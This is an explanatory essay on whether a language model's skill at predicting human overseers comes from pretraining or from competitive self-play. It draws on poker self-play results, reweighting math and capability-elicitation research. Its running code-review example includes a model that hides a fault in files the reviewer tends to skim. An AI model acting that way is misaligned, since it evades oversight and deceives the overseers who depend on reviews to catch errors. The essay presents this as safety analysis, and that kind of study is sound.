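# Telling inherited knowledge of people apart from opponent modeling learned in competitive training

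## Background: two places a model can learn about people

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages, and at least two of these stages can teach it to predict what people will do. In the first, the model learns from an enormous body of text, most of it by people and much of it about them. In the second, which comes later and only for some models, developers have the model play games or negotiate against other players and reward it for doing well. If a model that has gone through both stages is good at anticipating the people who check its work, it is hard to tell which stage the skill came from, because the second stage starts with whatever the model learned in the first.

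### From text prediction to reward

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a document from the text before it. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. The model at the end of this stage is called the base model.

Predicting text often requires some understanding of the people in it. *The persona selection model* (2026), a post from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a story that one of its base models helped to write. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing the same job for months, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. Continuing such a story plausibly requires some model of what Linda believes and what David wants, just as continuing a forum argument requires a model of the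 people arguing. A model's *inherited human model* is whatever it can predict or infer about people because of pretraining on text.

Post-training follows pretraining and consists of imitation of example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and an update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The model isn't shown a correct answer, so it can't be rewarded for an approach it never tries.

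Reward can also pull a model too far from where it started. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, lists the symptoms: repeated text, sudden switches of language, mathematics that is easy to follow and wildly wrong. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen earlier copy, the reference model:

reward used in training = task reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

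Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a number the developer sets. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π − log π_ref over text that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows when the model in training gives high probability to text that the reference model would rarely produce.

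The best possible model under this rule gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a probability proportional to π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the task reward. It therefore reweights the answers that the reference model could already give. Suppose β = 0.1 and one answer earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0. If the reference model gives the winning answer once in a hundred tries, the best possible model gives it more than 99 times in a hundred, but if the reference model gives it once in a billion tries, that rises only to about once in 45,000.

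A strong penalty therefore favors the view that training mostly brings out what was already there. But developers often leave the penalty out. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course, Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, have none. Among self-play methods, *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty, while the system in the next few paragraphs sets it to zero. Lambert says that even without the penalty, reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to its starting point, because the model learns only from its own samples. How close has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the recipe.

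### One round of a card game

Competitive training is reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on doing well against other players. It is called self-play when those players are copies or earlier versions of the same model. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on simple two-player games, including Kuhn poker.

Kuhn poker has three cards: jack, queen and king. Each of the two players puts in one chip and gets one card, and the third card stays hidden. A player may check (pass) or bet one more chip. A player facing a bet may fold, giving up the chip already in, or call by matching the bet, after which the higher card wins. A language model receives all this as text. *MEMO* (2026), a separate paper on games between language models, prints a typical prompt, which contains the rules for a three-round game and the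 model's current position. The model is Player 0, holds the queen, and may fold or call Player 1's bet.

Player 0 loses one chip by folding. Calling wins two chips if the opponent holds the jack and loses two if the opponent holds the king, so calling is better only if the chance of a jack is above one in four. Before the bet, jack and king were equally likely. If the opponent bets with every king and bluffs with a fraction *q* of jacks, the chance of a jack given a bet is *q*/(1 + *q*), which is above one in four when *q* is above one third.

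The rules don't specify *q*, so the player has to estimate it from earlier rounds or from a general idea of how such opponents behave. Learning to make this estimate could teach a model something about other players. Liu and colleagues print an excerpt of reasoning in which the model does roughly this. It notes that the opponent held the king in both previous rounds, guesses that the opponent has strong cards or bluffs habitually, and plans its bet accordingly. A model's *acquired opponent model* is whatever it can predict or infer about other players *only* because of competitive training.

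In SPIRAL, the same model plays both roles in a game, with a different opening instruction for each. At every turn it writes out some reasoning and then a move. Rewards are given only at the end of the game, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The training program keeps a running average of results for each role, so that the model isn't credited for an advantage built into the role. After each game the average moves a twentieth of the way toward the new result, and the gap between the result and the new average sets the direction and size of the update. If Player 0's average was −0.10 and Player 0 wins, the average moves to −0.045 and the gap is 1.045. The update makes everything Player 0 wrote during that game, including the reasoning, somewhat more probable and everything Player 1 wrote somewhat less probable, regardless of which sentences of the reasoning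 helped.

Then the updated model plays both sides again, so the opponent has improved exactly as much as the player. Liu and colleagues ran 400 such steps, with 128 samples in each. Against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, the model won 52.3% of games near the start and 50.9% near the end. The win rate should stay flat when both sides improve together, so progress shows up only in games against other opponents.

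The opponent is always a copy of the model, so it bluffs the way a language model does. It remains open whether an estimate of *q* learned this way carries over to anyone else. *Stratagem* (2026) raises the worry that self-play may reward rules of thumb like "King beats Queen" as readily as reasoning that would be useful elsewhere.

### What the card game did to other scores

SPIRAL drew attention because training on Kuhn poker alone improved the model's results on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Its average score was 43.4, compared with 34.0 for the base model. Its score rose from 47.2 to 57.7 on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and from 29.4 to 42.4 on Minerva Math. *MARSHAL* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains outside games after self-play.

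The size of the effect depends on how one measures the base model. Liu and colleagues give a second set of figures, with averages of 32.9 and 41.6, and the gains in their abstract (8.6 points in mathematics, 8.4 in general reasoning) match that set. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the trained model scores 76.4 in both sets, but the base model scores 65.8 in one and 73.4 in the other, so the gain from poker is either 10.6 points or 3.0.

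Competition alone does not seem to be enough to raise the average score. After training on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, the same model averaged 33.4 when the opponent was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29.6 when it was Mistral Small 3, both below the base model. Competition is not necessary either, since ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with no opponent, brought the average to 46.0. The model did not have to predict a person in any of these tests, so SPIRAL is evidence about how self-play affects reasoning, and only indirectly about how it affects a model's grasp of people.

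### The code reviewer

A human overseer is a person who reviews, grades, approves or corrects a model's work. Modeling an overseer means predicting or inferring something about that particular person, such as what they will accept, what they tend to miss, or what they believe about the work.

Suppose a programmer reviews changes to a company's code. She rejects anything without tests, is relaxed about naming, and reads long changes less carefully after the first few files. A model sees a dozen of her past reviews and must predict whether she will approve a new change. The right answer is whatever she does, even when she is wrong about the code. In this invented example, the base model gets 140 of 200 new cases right, and the same model gets 156 right after competitive training. At least four things could explain the 16 extra correct predictions.

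One possibility is that the model learned a new skill at modeling others. Hundreds of rounds of guessing a hidden card from a visible bet may have taught it to infer what someone knows and wants from what they do, and the reviewer's past decisions are the same kind of evidence as a bet. For this explanation to be right, the skill would have to generalize from a three-card game against a copy of the model to a human reviewer with a backlog of code.

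Or the training may have added nothing about people. The text that models learn from includes many discussions of code, including reviewers' complaints, so the base model may already have had what it needed to predict this reviewer but not used it reliably. Training that makes a model do reliably what it could already do is, roughly, elicitation. Anthropic's summary of *The persona selection model* describes post-training in general in a similar way, as mostly refining a character from the range that pretraining supplied. But that theory is more about character than skill, and *The persona selection model* allows that post-training can add new capabilities. Its example is the special syntax Claude uses to call software tools, which no character in the pretraining text could have known.

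The SPIRAL scores suggest a third possible explanation, better general reasoning. A model that reads code more carefully will notice a missing test or an off-by-one error. The reviewer often notices them too, so the model will predict her better even if its understanding of her hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in their runs, and explicit expected-value calculations rose from 15% to 78% of the game reasoning it examined and from 12% to 28% of the mathematical reasoning. Such habits would help with almost any prediction task. If this explanation holds, the gain should be largest where the reviewer is right about the code, and small or absent where she lets a bad change through because she was skimming.

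The least interesting possible explanation is better rule-following and formatting. Base models often ramble, fail to commit to an answer, or put it where the scoring program can't find it. If 16 of the base model's 200 answers contained no readable verdict, formatting alone could account for the whole gain. SPIRAL gives good reason to take this seriously. Liu and colleagues report results on three games for one run, and at the start of that run the average game lasted 1.69 moves. Nobody can win tic-tac-toe, one of the three, in fewer than five moves, and a round of Kuhn poker takes at least two, so many of those early games almost certainly ended when a player made an illegal or unreadable move. By step 128 the average was 7.63 moves, and the win rate at Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash had risen from 6.25% to 37.5%. Some of that early improvement must have come from learning to make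 legal moves.

These explanations can all be true at once, each with a share of the 16 cases.

### Why it matters which one is right

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system that models its human evaluators is a safety concern. First, such a model makes audits less informative. If a system with no model of the auditor produces a design that looks good, that is decent evidence that the design is good. The evidence is weaker if the system can predict what the auditor will approve, just as a reviewer's approval of code is weaker evidence when the code's author can tell which files she will skim. Second, a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to manipulate them, whether by hiding an activity from them or by talking them around. Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim that the case is decisive, and they concede that a system without any model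 of people may be hard to put to use.

A developer who accepts these arguments might decide never to train a model against opponents. If competitive training creates the skill, the model won't have it unless some other kind of training teaches it. If the skill is inherited, the decision achieves much less, because the base model already has the ability, and a well-chosen prompt or some quite different training could bring it out. The developer would then need to change the pretraining text instead. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. If general reasoning is responsible, giving up poker while continuing to train on mathematics would change little. If the gain was formatting, the model could predict the reviewer just as well before the training,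 and the base model's score of 140 was an underestimate.

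## New capability, elicitation and the cases between

A base model that foresees the reviewer's objection once in a thousand tries can make the prediction, but not reliably. To say whether poker taught the model something about the reviewer or only brought out what it already knew, we need a rule for deciding which abilities the base model had. Li and Liu (2026) propose one in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. Their position paper contains some mathematics but no experiments, though several other groups have run relevant experiments.

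### What a model can reach

Under the simplest rule, a model has a capability if it has any chance of showing it. No training could then create a capability, because a language model's support, the set of texts it gives a probability above zero, contains practically every text. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, so it isn't zero either. The base model therefore has some chance of correctly predicting the reviewer's next thousand decisions, with reasons. Developers often sample with settings that discard unlikely tokens, which rules some texts out, but they can switch those settings off. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about repeated attempts, saying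 that any reasonable model succeeds if given infinitely many.

Li and Liu use a narrower notion, *accessible support*, which is the set of behaviors that a model can produce in practice under finite budgets. A behavior here is a class of texts, such as every reply that addresses the reviewer's objection before it is raised, whatever the wording. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviors already in this set more reliable, and it creates a new capability if it adds behaviors that the model couldn't produce before within the same budget.

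The most common budget is a number of attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.001, pass@10 is about 1% and pass@1000 is about 63%. If *p* is one in a billion, pass@1000 is only about one in a million.

### How far a reward can tilt a model

The rule that the best possible model under a drift penalty is a reweighted reference model has a short proof. Li and Liu take the base model as the reference and write *p*₀(*y*|*x*) for the probability it gives to reply *y* after prompt *x*. Let *q*(*y*|*x*) be the trained model's probability and *R*(*x*,*y*) the reward. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

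Σ_y *q*(*y*|*x*) *R*(*x*,*y*) − β Σ_y *q*(*y*|*x*) log[*q*(*y*|*x*) / *p*₀(*y*|*x*)]

while the probabilities still add up to 1. At the best *q*, moving a sliver of probability from one reply to another can't improve the total, so an extra sliver must be worth the same on every reply. Its worth is the derivative of the expression with respect to *q*(*y*|*x*), which gives

*R*(*x*,*y*) − β log[*q*(*y*|*x*) / *p*₀(*y*|*x*)] − β = *c*

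where *c* is the same for all replies to that prompt. Solving for *q* gives

*q**(*y*|*x*) = *p*₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*R*(*x*,*y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the result for reply *a* by the result for reply *b* removes *Z*:

*q**(*a*|*x*) / *q**(*b*|*x*) = [*p*₀(*a*|*x*) / *p*₀(*b*|*x*)] × exp([*R*(*x*,*a*) − *R*(*x*,*b*)]/β)

So the new odds are the old odds times a factor that depends only on the reward advantage and β.

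Suppose a reply suited to the reviewer has a base probability of 0.001 and earns a reward of 1, while every other reply earns 0. Its odds start at 1 to 999. At β = 0.1 the factor is *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, and the reply ends up with a probability of about 96%. At β = 0.2 the factor is only *e*⁵, about 148, and the probability is about 13%. The same calculation for rarer replies gives:

| Base probability | At β = 0.2 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
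|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 45,000 | 33% |

Halving β can turn a rare answer into the model's usual one. Someone who compared only the first answer before and after training might mistake this for a new skill, even though sampling the untrained model a few thousand times would have produced the same answer.

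Real training need not reach this optimum, and Li and Liu say explicitly that they don't assume it does. In the bottom right cell, a reply's probability rises from one in a billion to 33%, but the model has to produce the reply before the reward can reinforce it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small model with β = 0.05 for up to 1,000 steps, with batches of 32 and 8 attempts per prompt, for a total of at most 256,000 attempts. A reply whose probability stayed at one in a billion would have about one chance in 4,000 of appearing at all in that many attempts.

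The formula has another limitation, which matters for any claim that reinforcement learning "only reweights" the base model. Any trained model *q* is the optimum for the reward β log(*q*/*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the base model. Li and Liu use this trick to fit imitation training into the same mathematics. Since the base model gives almost every text some probability, nearly every change counts as reweighting, so the claim is not very informative unless we also know how rare the behavior was in the base model.

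### Four regimes

Li and Liu sort post-training gains by where the behavior stood beforehand.

In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the base model already produces the behavior stably, and the training examples or preferences cover it well. Much instruction following and formatting belongs here. Learning to end each prediction with a readable "approve" or "reject" is almost certainly an example.

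In *tail reweighting*, the behavior is rare but appears under repeated sampling, perhaps once in a thousand replies. Li and Liu consider this the case people most easily mistake for the creation of a new capability, because the gain on a benchmark can be large. They add that if reinforcement learning outperforms imitation, this proves little when the imitated examples contained none of the rare successes. The fair comparison is with imitation of the model's own samples, selected by the same reward.

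*Barrier-crossing discovery* requires a series of unlikely steps. To predict that the reviewer will approve a faulty change, the model might have to notice in her old reviews that she skims after the third file, work out which faults in the new change sit in later files, and then trust this over its own judgment of the code. Suppose there are eight such steps and the model takes each one correctly a tenth of the time. It then completes the whole chain once in a hundred million attempts. But if each correct step is preserved so that the next attempt can start from it, the model needs only 80 attempts on average. Search and rewards for intermediate steps can both preserve progress in this way, and tools or interaction can supply information that makes a step easier. A barrier has the same low probability of success as a very thin tail, but it also has partial successes that training can build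 on.

In the *unsupported* regime, there are no examples to imitate and no successes to reward. If the reviewer's company adopted a secret rule last week, no amount of reward will make a model apply it until the rule is revealed in some form. Li and Liu describe this regime as the case *p*₀ = 0. But *p*₀ is almost never exactly zero, for the same reason that strict support was useless, so the regime makes sense only as a practical limit.

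Self-play is hard to classify as new capability or elicitation from the training method alone. It is a form of interaction, which Li and Liu list among the ways to extend what a model can do. But when the other player is a copy of the model, the only outside information is the rules of the game and who won.

### Combining two inherited skills

Perhaps the base model can infer a person's habits from their past decisions and can trace what a code change does, but has never combined these inherited abilities to predict what a reviewer will do.

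Yuan and colleagues created a controlled example of this case by teaching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform strings of letters, each under a meaningless name such as func_16. They then hid the definitions and applied reinforcement learning to problems that chain two functions, rewarding only the correct final string. On chains the model had not seen in this training, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% for three functions and from 1% to 15% for four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy near zero for both lengths. Before the two-function training, more than half of the model's failures on chains of three came from ignoring the chain. Afterward that mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

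Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the opposite, and they describe their result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned arithmetic in a number system with scrambled symbols and then practiced on chains of three to five small problems. It improved only if its earlier examples had included chains of two, and made no progress if they had covered only the separate skills.

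An experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) probably explains much of the disagreement. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings: move the first digit to the end, and add three to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem that mixed them, even in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning on mixed problems, two of the models remained at zero, while Gemma-3-1B reached 48% on the first attempt, averaged over three runs. The logs showed that Gemma improved because it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which gave reinforcement learning some correct answers to reward. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that had stayed at zero, also improved when it was given 100 worked examples of mixed problems before reinforcement learning. Its first-attempt accuracy was 6%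 after the examples and 45% after reinforcement learning.

The two earlier results fit this pattern. Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning on chains of two, where occasional success is likely, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues started on chains of three. In Li and Liu's terms, these first combinations seem to be in the tail. Rewarding them can lead to longer combinations that the original model couldn't reach in any ordinary number of attempts, which makes them new capabilities by Li and Liu's definition.

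A combined skill of this kind needs both pretraining, which supplied the parts, and the later training that joined them. An experimenter who removed only one of these stages and saw the skill vanish could easily attribute the whole skill to that stage.

Poker also gives no practice in combining anything with code review. *OMEGA (2025)* reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training (2026)* concludes that drilling separate skills may not be enough. Yuan and colleagues provide one encouraging precedent for transfer. After practice in chaining string functions, their model improved from about 17% to 35% on a number puzzle it had never practiced in that way, provided that it already had the puzzle's basic skills.

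### Using an inherited skill without a prompt

The base model may give a good answer to "What does this reviewer tend to overlook?" but never address that question when asked only whether she will approve a change. If training makes it address the question every time, has it gained a capability?

It hasn't by Li and Liu's definition, as long as the budget includes trying a few prompts. Two experiments suggest that such gains can be large. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model two methods for solving arithmetic problems, each suited to one type of problem. The model at first chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem and to apply both methods better, and its accuracy on longer problems rose from 47% to 96%. A model that had seen only one method went from 57% to 58%.

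In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a trained model's skill they could recover by steering its base model. The base model generated the text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, a classifier derived from the trained model selected one of 5 to 15 reasoning habits, such as checking a result, and they shifted the base model's internal activity in that direction. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering roughly 5–12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gain on mathematics tests. For models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, it recovered 11%. The steering directions were fitted to the trained model's own output, so they may have carried over a little of its skill, but a dozen or so fixed directions leave little room for that. Reinforcement learning seems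 mostly to have taught the four models when to use reasoning skills they already had.

For oversight, though, when a model uses an ability may be what matters. A reviewer would never ask a model to consider, before submitting its work, what she overlooks. A model that starts doing so unasked has become harder to supervise, even if a prompt could have produced the same reasoning in the base model.

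### Learning one person's habits within a conversation

The information that this reviewer stops reading carefully after the third file comes from the dozen reviews in the prompt, not from pretraining or poker. *From Grind to Grasp (2026)* defines a capability by the targets a system can reach within stated work budgets and input limits, and distinguishes what the system has stored from assistance in the input. The reviews are assistance, so a fair comparison gives both models the same ones.

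The model already has the ability to learn about a reviewer from reviews in its prompt, and it may need very little evidence to do so. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that one example can settle which of many rules applies. The paper discusses training examples, but the same logic holds for a prompt. If the base model already distinguishes 16 types of reviewer, one comment that only a single type would write removes all the uncertainty, which is four bits (log₂ 16). A model that has to work out the type from scratch would need many more reviews.

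The budget here is the number of reviews. If the base model needs twelve to reach a given accuracy and the trained model needs three, training has created a capability at a budget of three and only improved reliability at a budget of twelve. The clearest sign of a new skill would be a kind of habit the base model can't pick up from any number of reviews that fit in its prompt.

### Knowledge that a little fine-tuning brings out

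Sometimes no prompt elicits a capability, but brief further training (fine-tuning) on a few examples does. Donoway and colleagues note that latent and absent capabilities can look identical before this training. They propose to distinguish the two by how much information the model has to absorb from the examples. Just before the model trains on each of *n* examples, they record the surprisal of the right answer, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives it, in bits. Their measure, excess description length, is the sum of these surprisals minus *n* times the finished model's average surprisal on new examples.

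Suppose a model learns to predict 200 of the reviewer's verdicts. It starts out guessing, at 1 bit of surprise per verdict, and finishes at 0.3 bits. If the knowledge was latent, surprise might drop to 0.3 after five examples, and the measure would be 3.5 bits. If the model has to learn her habits gradually, with surprise falling in a straight line across all 200, the measure would be about 70 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases. However, the measure depends on the training method, and learning the answer format produces an early burst of improvement that can look like something more interesting. Donoway and colleagues also define the measure for labeled examples, so applying it to self-play would take extra work.

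In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by training a small set of added parameters, and limited how many of these could change. One target was pretending to have run code, a behavior that an earlier search had found in the model. Two others, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, had not turned up in that search. When only 5% of the added parameters could change, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for fake code execution and 0% for the other two. When all of them could change, the difference disappeared. These behaviors are tendencies rather than skills, since the model was surely able to write an angry sentence, but the result shows that conclusions from such tests can depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning.

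Li and Liu include optimization among the budgets that define accessible support, so a small amount of fine-tuning can count as a way of reaching capabilities the model already has. The optimization budget has to be limited, however, because a large enough one would cover the competitive training itself, and then nothing the model learned from that training could count as new.

### The budget has to be part of the claim

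The same objection applies to all four cases. A reply with a probability of 0.001 is unlikely to appear in ten attempts but very likely to appear in five thousand, so whether the same training run counts as creating a capability or eliciting one depends on how many attempts the experimenter makes. If so, the distinction seems to be about the experimenter rather than the model.

Li and Liu accept the premise. They hold that what a model can reach always depends on the base model, the sampling method, the way of scoring answers and the compute budget, and that a claim about capability should explain how the gain came about. In practice, this means a claim must name its budget. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts (2026)* shows the confusion that can arise otherwise. Its discussion presents the results of one training method both as capability expansion and as elicitation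 of latent capability, descriptions that could both be correct at different budgets.

I would not rely too heavily on that reply, because a researcher who picks the budget after seeing the results can get either answer.

It helps to fix the budget in advance and match it to a purpose. Someone worried about what outsiders could extract from a published base model should allow thousands of attempts and some fine-tuning. One attempt with an ordinary prompt is more suitable for judging the behavior of a deployed model that answers once. Qu suggests setting the threshold by the number of attempts made during training, though the Gemma result shows that even this can mislead when the test problems differ from the training problems.

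Pass@10 can't show whether a model predicts the reviewer's yes-or-no verdicts, because ten coin tosses would include at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time. A usable claim would be that the trained model, given twelve of her reviews and one attempt per case, predicts at least 75% of her verdicts on new changes. The base model would also have to stay below 75% with each of fifty prompts and after fine-tuning on up to 100 examples.

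### Does reinforcement learning create capabilities?

Many researchers would say that reinforcement learning plainly creates new capabilities. Checking an answer is often easier than writing an example solution, so a reward can lead a model to strategies that nobody demonstrated. Li and Liu agree that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but they object to crediting the label "reinforcement learning" itself. On their account, a reward creates a capability only when combined with a process that changes what the model can reach, such as search, interaction or new information. On this view, the strong examples are cases of barrier-crossing discovery.

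The best recent evidence counts somewhat against this answer. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which fixed rules replace groups of letters with single letters. In pretraining, it saw only single steps, such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". It then had to reduce long strings to one letter, and on the harder problems the step-by-step solution exceeded the length limit. The model was rewarded for a correct final letter and got no help with the steps. After several thousand updates, it began to use valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and solved problems that the base model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits. In 7 of 9 circuits, it correctly applied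 a shortcut that the training had never required.

Training alone extended what the model could do, without search, tools or outside information. Most of the training problems were short enough to solve step by step, and success on these strengthened the steps from which the model later built shortcuts. Each update also changed the model that produced the next round of attempts. The reweighting formula leaves this out because it compares only a fixed starting point with an end point. A shortcut that is too rare to find at the start can become merely uncommon halfway through, so the model sometimes produces it and is rewarded. Li and Liu's definition still applies, since the trained model did reach something new within a fixed budget. Their list of causes should probably include repeated training on problems of graded difficulty.

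The choice of algorithm mattered too. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave a second copy of the model the same problems and the same reward, but trained it to imitate its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first and then stalled. Imitation copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid shortcuts that happened to do no harm, whereas reinforcement learning also made steps less likely when they were common in failed attempts at the same problem. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar gap on chains of three functions, where imitation never got above 2.6%. So the choice of algorithm can affect how likely a new capability is to appear, although it doesn't settle whether a given capability is new.

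Self-play gets harder as the player improves, because the opponent improves just as fast. That makes it a plausible way to build new procedures from inherited parts. But Kuhn poker rewards only the steps that help win at Kuhn poker, so a new way of reading people would have to help win that game before it could be useful with a code reviewer.

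## Predicting someone, inferring their beliefs and acting on them

In the code-review example, competitive training raised the model's correct predictions from 140 to 156 out of 200. That score measures prediction, which is only one of the things "modeling an overseer" can mean. It doesn't show whether the model has worked out why the reviewer decides as she does, can turn a prediction into a sensible action, or would do so unasked. Training can improve any one of these without changing the others.

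*Forecasting* means predicting what the person will do next. Suppose the model learns that the reviewer approves nine in ten of the changes that reach her on a Friday afternoon. This improves its forecasts, even though it has not inferred whether she is tired, generous or clearing her queue before the weekend.

*Inference* means working out the beliefs or goals behind the behavior. Suppose the reviewer approves changes to the payment code because she believes that automated tests cover it, but a colleague has switched those tests off. Inferring her belief doesn't improve a model's score if the model already predicted that she would approve. The difference would appear once she learned that the tests were off, because a model that used only her record would keep predicting approval.

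*Response* means choosing a good action, given a forecast and a goal. A model may correctly predict that a code reviewer will reject a change for lack of tests, and still submit it without them. If training teaches the model to write the tests first, its response has improved but its forecasts have not.

*Disposition* means whether the model uses these abilities unprompted, and for what purpose. Two models could predict a reviewer's verdicts equally well and, if asked, explain equally well how to get a faulty change past her. They differ in disposition if only one of them puts the fault in a file she will skim.

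Predicting someone, inferring their beliefs and acting on them each need a separate test. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives a typical rule for scoring responses. The scorer calculates the payoff of every available action under the model's stated belief and checks whether the model chose an action with the highest payoff. If the model stated several possibilities with probabilities, the scorer uses expected payoffs. A model can pass with a false belief, since the rule checks only whether its action fits the belief it stated.

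### Good forecasts with poor play, and the reverse

People usually act on their predictions. Someone who notices that an opponent always plays rock will start playing paper. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) found in *Position*, a paper on tests of how well models understand others, that language models could predict an opponent's moves but fail to use the predictions. They had models play rock-paper-scissors for 100 rounds against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, it would have fallen short of perfect play by 0.05 points per round. It actually fell short by 0.97, almost as far as random play, which falls short by 1.

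Llama-3 70B, a later model, fell short by 0.24 points per round even when the prompt contained the opponent's actual next move. A simple program that kept a table of results fell short by only 0.08, though it started with no knowledge of the opponent or the payoffs.

Those models are old. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length before answering, did much better, falling short by just 0.07 points per round. Its play reflected more about the opponent than its stated predictions did. When asked, it predicted only 63.7% of the opponent's moves correctly, and the best replies to those predictions would have fallen short by 0.54 points per round.

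In Riemer and colleagues' results, the Llama-2 chat models tended to predict worse than the base models but play better. For the 70B model, prediction accuracy fell from 96.8% to 92.1%, while the shortfall in play shrank from 0.97 to 0.86, though the change in play was within the margin of error. An experimenter who compared a base model with its later versions only by asking for predictions would conclude that post-training had damaged the model's understanding of its opponent.

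The gap between predicting and acting persists. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses it as the "knowing-doing gap". *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three more recent open models in repeated two-action games against opponents with a fixed strategy. In about 95% of games, the models would have earned more by playing the best reply to the opponent strategy decoded from their internal activations. They also made poor use of the strategies they stated in words. The prompt required a single letter with no reasoning, which may have widened the gap.

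*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) finds that in poker and other games with hidden information, the accuracy of a model's stated belief has no consistent relation to how often its action follows from that belief. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) finds that identifying the opponent helps a model find the best action in most of the games tested, but that a model can also find it without identifying the opponent.

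### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

Grading a model's inferences about a person is hard because nobody has a record of what the person believed at each moment. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, avoided this problem by using computer programs as opponents. Their game is a simple form of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the actions match and loses a point if they differ, and the hider's payoff is the reverse.

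Some opponents are programs that reason about the other player. The simplest, ToM0, estimates how often the other player picks each action. ToM1 and ToM2 treat the other player as a learner who is also trying to predict them. In every round, the program contains an exact probability for the model's next action (its belief) and an exact probability for its own. If a seeking program assigns an 80% probability to the model choosing action 1, it will be more likely to choose action 1 itself, so the hiding model should choose action 0.

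Xie and colleagues divide play into a chain:

history → forecast of the opponent's action → best response to that forecast → action → payoff

A model can infer an opponent's belief from the history of play and use it to forecast what the opponent will do, although it can sometimes forecast without inferring the belief. Each main test of live play consisted of 20 matches of 50 rounds.

Fine-tuning improved play considerably. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 9,600 decisions from recorded games, each labeled with the action that would have won the round. In matches against ToM2, the model's average score rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points when seeking and from −14.4 to −1.2 when hiding. As seeker, it had won about 18 rounds in 50 before fine-tuning and won about 26 afterward.

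This improvement is weaker evidence of opponent modeling than it looks. A player who tosses a fair coin averages zero in this game against any opponent, so most of the improvement requires only that the model stop being predictable. The improvement also did not carry over reliably. Against GPT-5.4, a much stronger language model, the fine-tuned model averaged +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider.

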